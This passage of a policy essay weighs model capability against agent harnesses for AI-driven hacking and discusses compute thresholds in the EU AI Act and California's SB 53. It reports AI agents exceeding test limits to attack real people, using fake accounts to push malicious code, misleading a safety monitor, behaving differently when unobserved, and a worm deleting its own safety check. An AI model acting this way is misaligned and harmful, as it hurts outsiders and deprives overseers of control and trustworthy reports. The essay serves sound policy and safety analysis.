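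Skill at breaking in is incomplete as well, since even Claude Mythos 5 failed to finish the hardest of AISI's simulated networks.

The researchers who proposed the concept estimated that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They extended two trends: the length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every seven months, and the length of hacking tasks every eight. As a rough illustration, suppose the best models of April 2026 could just manage an attack that takes an expert 20 hours. At one doubling every eight months, they would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, after two years. They would reach 1,000 hours, about six months of work, by early 2030. The estimate assumes that the trends continue and that success at longer tasks is a good proxy for success against opponents who fight back.

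Such opponents are the main reason to doubt premise 1 at this level. Defenders who want to remove an agent will look for obstacles that the developer of its harness didn't foresee. The model then has to work out a response by itself, and Zhou and Freeman found that modest models were bad at this even without opposition.

An agent working for a government would need fewer of the five abilities, because people could rent its servers and restart it after a shutdown, though doing so might reveal who they are. A catastrophe could also happen without a runaway agent. An attack on a rival's military systems might accidentally reach computers connected with nuclear weapons and leave leaders little time to find out what had happened. This scenario doesn't depend on premise 4 or 5, but the agent would still have to get into some of the best-protected networks in the world.

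### METR's view of the strongest models

Anthropic's strongest models offer a useful test of how much an agent's surroundings matter, because agents inside the company already have good harnesses and a lot of computing power nearby. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether such models could cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

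Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training meant to make the models behave well. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

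If the risk from frontier models is low mainly because they lack capability, a modest model in the same position should be even less able to cause a catastrophe. This is the best support for the capability claim at the highest level of harm. But it rests on a judgement from a review that Jurkovic and colleagues describe as "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It also concerns models that go wrong by themselves, and a group that deliberately built an agent to cause a catastrophe could make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

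Limited capability is only a temporary protection against catastrophic harm. In 2025 METR cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as one reason for thinking that its risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR had much more access to Anthropic's data and again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

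### Dangers that grow with capability

Under the scaffolding claim, a better model is mainly a more skilful one. Some researchers worry that better models also become dangerous in new ways, for example by deceiving people or planning ways to get around their supervisors. If they are right, a modest model with good tools would pose a different kind of threat, not just a smaller one.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 give this worry some support. The institute asked the model to retrieve data from a simulated network, with its hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which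 it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions aimed at hacking outsiders in the UK tests.

Haiku only had to fill in one form to submit its false tip. Posing as several people to wear down a developer is much closer to strategy, because the model has to anticipate how someone will react and keep its story consistent.

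The evidence of concealment is weaker. Anthropic reviewed the four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems and found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and when the company later tested new monitoring software on the record of the incident, that reasoning persuaded the monitor too. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A model can therefore mislead its supervisors without planning to, and a more persuasive model will presumably do so more often.

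More capable models don't always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. If they do detect it, the 30% figure may understate how often they would take such actions on a real network.

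## Whether rules and safety tests should apply to models or to whole systems

Claude Sonnet 4 broke into only 3 of Incalmo's 40 simulated company networks when it typed its own commands, but into 37 when it could use the researchers' software. A safety test of the model alone might have missed the danger that a test of the whole system would have shown. Lawmakers can concentrate on the few companies that train the most capable models if the model's capability sets the limit on harm. If tools, permissions and weak targets matter more, they also have to deal with the people who run agents, rent out servers or leave machines unprotected.

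### Laws that select models by training compute

Rules in the European Union and California both start with the model. They select models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a model with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

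Developers of systemic-risk models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of other models have much lighter duties. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the articles, those who release these other models under an open-source licence don't have to supply technical documentation, but they must still summarise the training data.

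The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, require safety measures and ask a developer to withdraw the model, according to the European Commission. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

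The California Legislature set a threshold ten times higher in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

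"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes cyberattacks that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer might therefore escape responsibility by showing that a modest model in the same harness would have done as much damage. The dispute between the scaffolding claim and the capability claim could then matter in court.

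SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California has no substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis from the California Assembly.

The Hugging Face intrusion has increased pressure for stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models carried out the attack. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent checks, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has also inspired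 similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Which side of the lines the models fall on

The standard estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, these figures apply only to the parameters it uses for that token.

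The hacking agent that Wei and colleagues improved for less than $36 ran on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 20 trillion tokens, for example, the total would be

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24,

which is 38% of the EU's line and 4% of California's. The model would have reached the EU's line only at 52 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its later Qwen3 models, so the older model was very probably below both lines.

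The same calculation gives the number of tokens at which each of the other models would cross the lines.

| Model | Where it appeared | Parameters used per token | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California) | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Anthropic's tests of setting up a model | 9 billion | 185 trillion | 1,850 trillion | Below both |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Palisade's self-copying agents | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 620 trillion | Below both |
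| Unnamed 2025 model | The Toronto worm | At most 160 billion | At least 10 trillion | At least 100 trillion | Below California's, unclear for the EU's |
| GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's eight test devices | About 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion | Near the EU's, below California's |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's December networks | About 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | Probably between the two |

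The limit for the Toronto model comes from its hardware, because a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 160 billion parameters at half a byte each. If the model was a mixture of experts, it used far fewer parameters for each token and was probably below the EU's threshold too.

The figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the assumption that it has the same design as GLM-5. Z.ai reported training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6.8 × 10^24 operations, about two thirds of the EU's threshold. The further training that produced GLM-5.2 may have raised the total above that threshold, so the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication test could be on either side of it.

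Kimi K3.1 Pro would need to have been trained on more than four times as many tokens as Qwen3 to reach the compute threshold in California's SB 53. The formula behind this estimate leaves out most reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, so Kimi may be closer to the threshold than the estimate indicates. If Kimi is below it, the law doesn't cover a model that did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

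Outsiders can't do this calculation for Claude or GPT models because Anthropic and OpenAI publish neither number. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators enforcing compute rules also depend on developers' self-reported figures, and no authority has an independent technical way to check them.

### Do the thresholds look in the wrong place?

Critics of the thresholds argue that regulators can no longer judge from training compute what a model can do in use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways capability grows after training. Users can spend more computation on each answer, put the model in a better harness, or compress it to run on ordinary hardware. Ansari suggests that a task that requires a model trained with 10^26 operations when it has one try might require one trained with only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try many times.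 The first figure is California's threshold, and the second is well below the EU's.

The experiments on harnesses support part of this argument. The modest models in the Toronto worm and in Palisade's tests harmed the machines they attacked, and most of them were probably below both lines. But extra attempts and better software didn't always make up for a weaker model. GPT-6 Astra led DeepSeek V4 Pro by at least 42 points on Terminal-Bench 4 in every harness researchers tried. These changes show only that training compute isn't the sole cause of capability at the frontier, so Ansari goes too far in treating them as proof that compute doesn't determine it.

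A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate with time. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 53 months. Training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in 20 months. Over time, the threshold therefore covers more of the new large models but misses more small ones that are as capable as the models it was meant to cover. California's Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions each year and can recommend changes, according to National Law Review, but it can't make them itself.

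The main reply is that the thresholds were never meant to cover every harmful agent. The California Legislature said it wanted to "track the frontier" and warn policymakers of serious risks from the most advanced systems, without burdening smaller companies. It also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. This approach makes sense if the worst harms require the most capable models, as the evidence on well-defended targets so far suggests.

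Compute also has a practical advantage over capability, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training ends. SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model that will cross the compute threshold, and the EU requires developers to notify the Commission when they know they are building one. Developers can't test hacking ability until there is a model to test, so even Ansari accepts training compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

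Thresholds can also help indirectly with modest models. A regulator who examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would have learned roughly what people could do with a model on a home computer by February 2026. But this warning comes too late for false police tips and attacks on default passwords, which modest models can already carry out.

### Rules that act on something else

Another approach still focuses on the model but tests it with the harness an attacker might build. Wei and colleagues propose that evaluators improve a hacking agent as an adversary would, within a fixed computing budget. In the earlier evaluations they compared, including those of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, evaluators allowed the models repeated attempts but did not let them refine their prompts, train on their own successes or redesign their workflows. Wei and colleagues also argue that American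 courts may consider foreseeable modifications when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm.

The EU's requirement for state-of-the-art adversarial testing could cover this kind of test, but it applies only to systemic-risk models, so the developers of most small models in the table probably don't have to meet it. Nobody can test a model with every future harness, and results that arrive after release do little to limit the use of copies people have already downloaded. As AISI points out, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The Commission can order a recall, but that would not remove the copies on people's own machines.

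**Duties on those who deploy agents.** The fitness class and the attack on Scott Shambaugh both began with an owner who gave an agent a lot of freedom and little supervision. The EU now requires certain AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI. Its main rules for high-risk systems will take effect later. *EU AI Act delays some rules, but others take effect* (Salivio, 2026) gives new deadlines of 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

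Reid and colleagues set out the measures organisations can use to control their agents in three situations: one organisation runs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet strangers on the open internet. An organisation has less control in each successive situation. The framework assumes that people follow the rules they have agreed to, so it is useful against accidents but offers little against criminals. Authorities also have to find out who runs an agent before they can enforce any duty. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had an anonymous owner who came forward voluntarily.

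**Identity checks by hosting and payment companies.** Egan and Heim have proposed that companies renting out advanced computing power check who their customers are, as banks must. Ansari explains that these checks are easier to apply to training a model than to running one, because training involves a large customer and a long contract, while running a model involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Researchers who study highly autonomous hacking agents also want such checks to cover AI agents, along with controls on the agents' access to money.

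Which models an identity check on GPU rentals would cover depends on the rental size at which it begins. A rule that made hosting companies identify anyone renting at least eight data-centre GPUs would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs eleven H200s even with strong compression. But it would miss GLM-5.2, which can fit on three, and Palisade's small Qwen model, which ran on one. A rule meant to stop modest models would have to cover people who rent a single GPU, many of whom are students and small businesses.

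None of this affects an agent that runs on its owner's GPU or on stolen machines. A worm that takes over a company's GPU is on a server whose legitimate customer has already passed the check. Guan and colleagues call AI companies' refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm for the same reason. Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling models in use, including monitoring and access limits. The technology for 15 is in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a capable state running its own models.

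Six agencies in five countries advise giving each agent only the access it needs. Their guidance is voluntary, but it works equally well with a weak or strong model.

An attacker who writes the harness can leave the limits out. If the owner does include them, an agent that can edit its own files might remove them, as the Toronto worm did with a safety check. Guan and colleagues concluded that containment has to operate from a level of the system that the agent can't reach. They enforced their block on network traffic outside the virtual machines, so the worm couldn't get out by rewriting its own code.

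Limiting what other accounts can access still helps against a self-hosted agent, because an agent that steals an employee's password gets only that employee's access. Administrator passwords made the Toronto worm spread much faster, so a company benefits from giving few accounts administrator access.

Stronger defences at the target, such as fixing weaknesses, separating network segments and using good passwords, work regardless of which model an attacker uses or where it runs. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encourages organisations to meet basic security standards and to use AI in their defence. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

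This approach is weak because the organisations most at risk are the least likely to follow the advice. Many small companies have no security staff, and the owner of a hijacked television box may not notice. It also puts the cost on victims, when a developer might have prevented some of the attacks more cheaply by not releasing a dangerous model. Even so, it is the only one of the five approaches that directly makes the attack harder when an agent runs an open-weight model on its operator's own hardware.

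### Using a frontier test to gain time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. When a test on a new closed model reveals a dangerous ability, defenders have until open models catch up to make that ability less useful. The lag is three to seven months by recent measurements.

Much of that time passes before any machine becomes safer. Suppose defenders need three months to test a new model, get access to it, find flaws with it and write the repairs. Owners then repair either 5% or 20% of the remaining vulnerable machines each week. The table shows how many machines are still vulnerable when attackers get the ability.

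| Attackers get the ability after | Weeks left for installing repairs | Still vulnerable at 5% a week | Still vulnerable at 20% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the shortest measured lag) | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's networks) | 9 | 63% | 13% |
| 7 months (the longest measured lag) | 17 | 42% | 2% |
| 11 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro's level on a gaming card) | 35 | 17% | Under 0.1% |

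The rates are invented, but they show that the speed of installation matters as much as the lag. With five months' notice, the test mostly protects owners who install quickly, such as a bank, but does little for slow ones, such as a neglected online shop.

Governments could gain more time by testing models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI use their strongest models internally first, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from that internal use, normally every three months. If this warning let repairs start three months earlier, the share of slow owners' machines still vulnerable after a five-month lag would fall from 63% to about 32%. But the summaries are confidential, so the warning helps only if officials can share enough of it with the people who write the repairs.

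Safety tests also need to include a good harness. If evaluators test only the bare model, attackers who later add a harness may gain a dangerous ability before the tests detect it. Defenders then need access to the model itself. But if they find thousands of flaws, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, attackers can use the published patches to find weaknesses in the old versions. A large batch of patches can therefore make organisations that are slow to install them less safe for a while, unless their suppliers install the patches automatically or the organisations disconnect machines that nobody can update.

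The method depends on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones. If an open-weight model took the lead, attackers would get any new ability on the day of its release, so only a test before release could give warning. The EU has some power to demand such a test, since its rules also cover foreign companies that offer models for download in Europe, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's power would depend on the model crossing a threshold that Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have reached.
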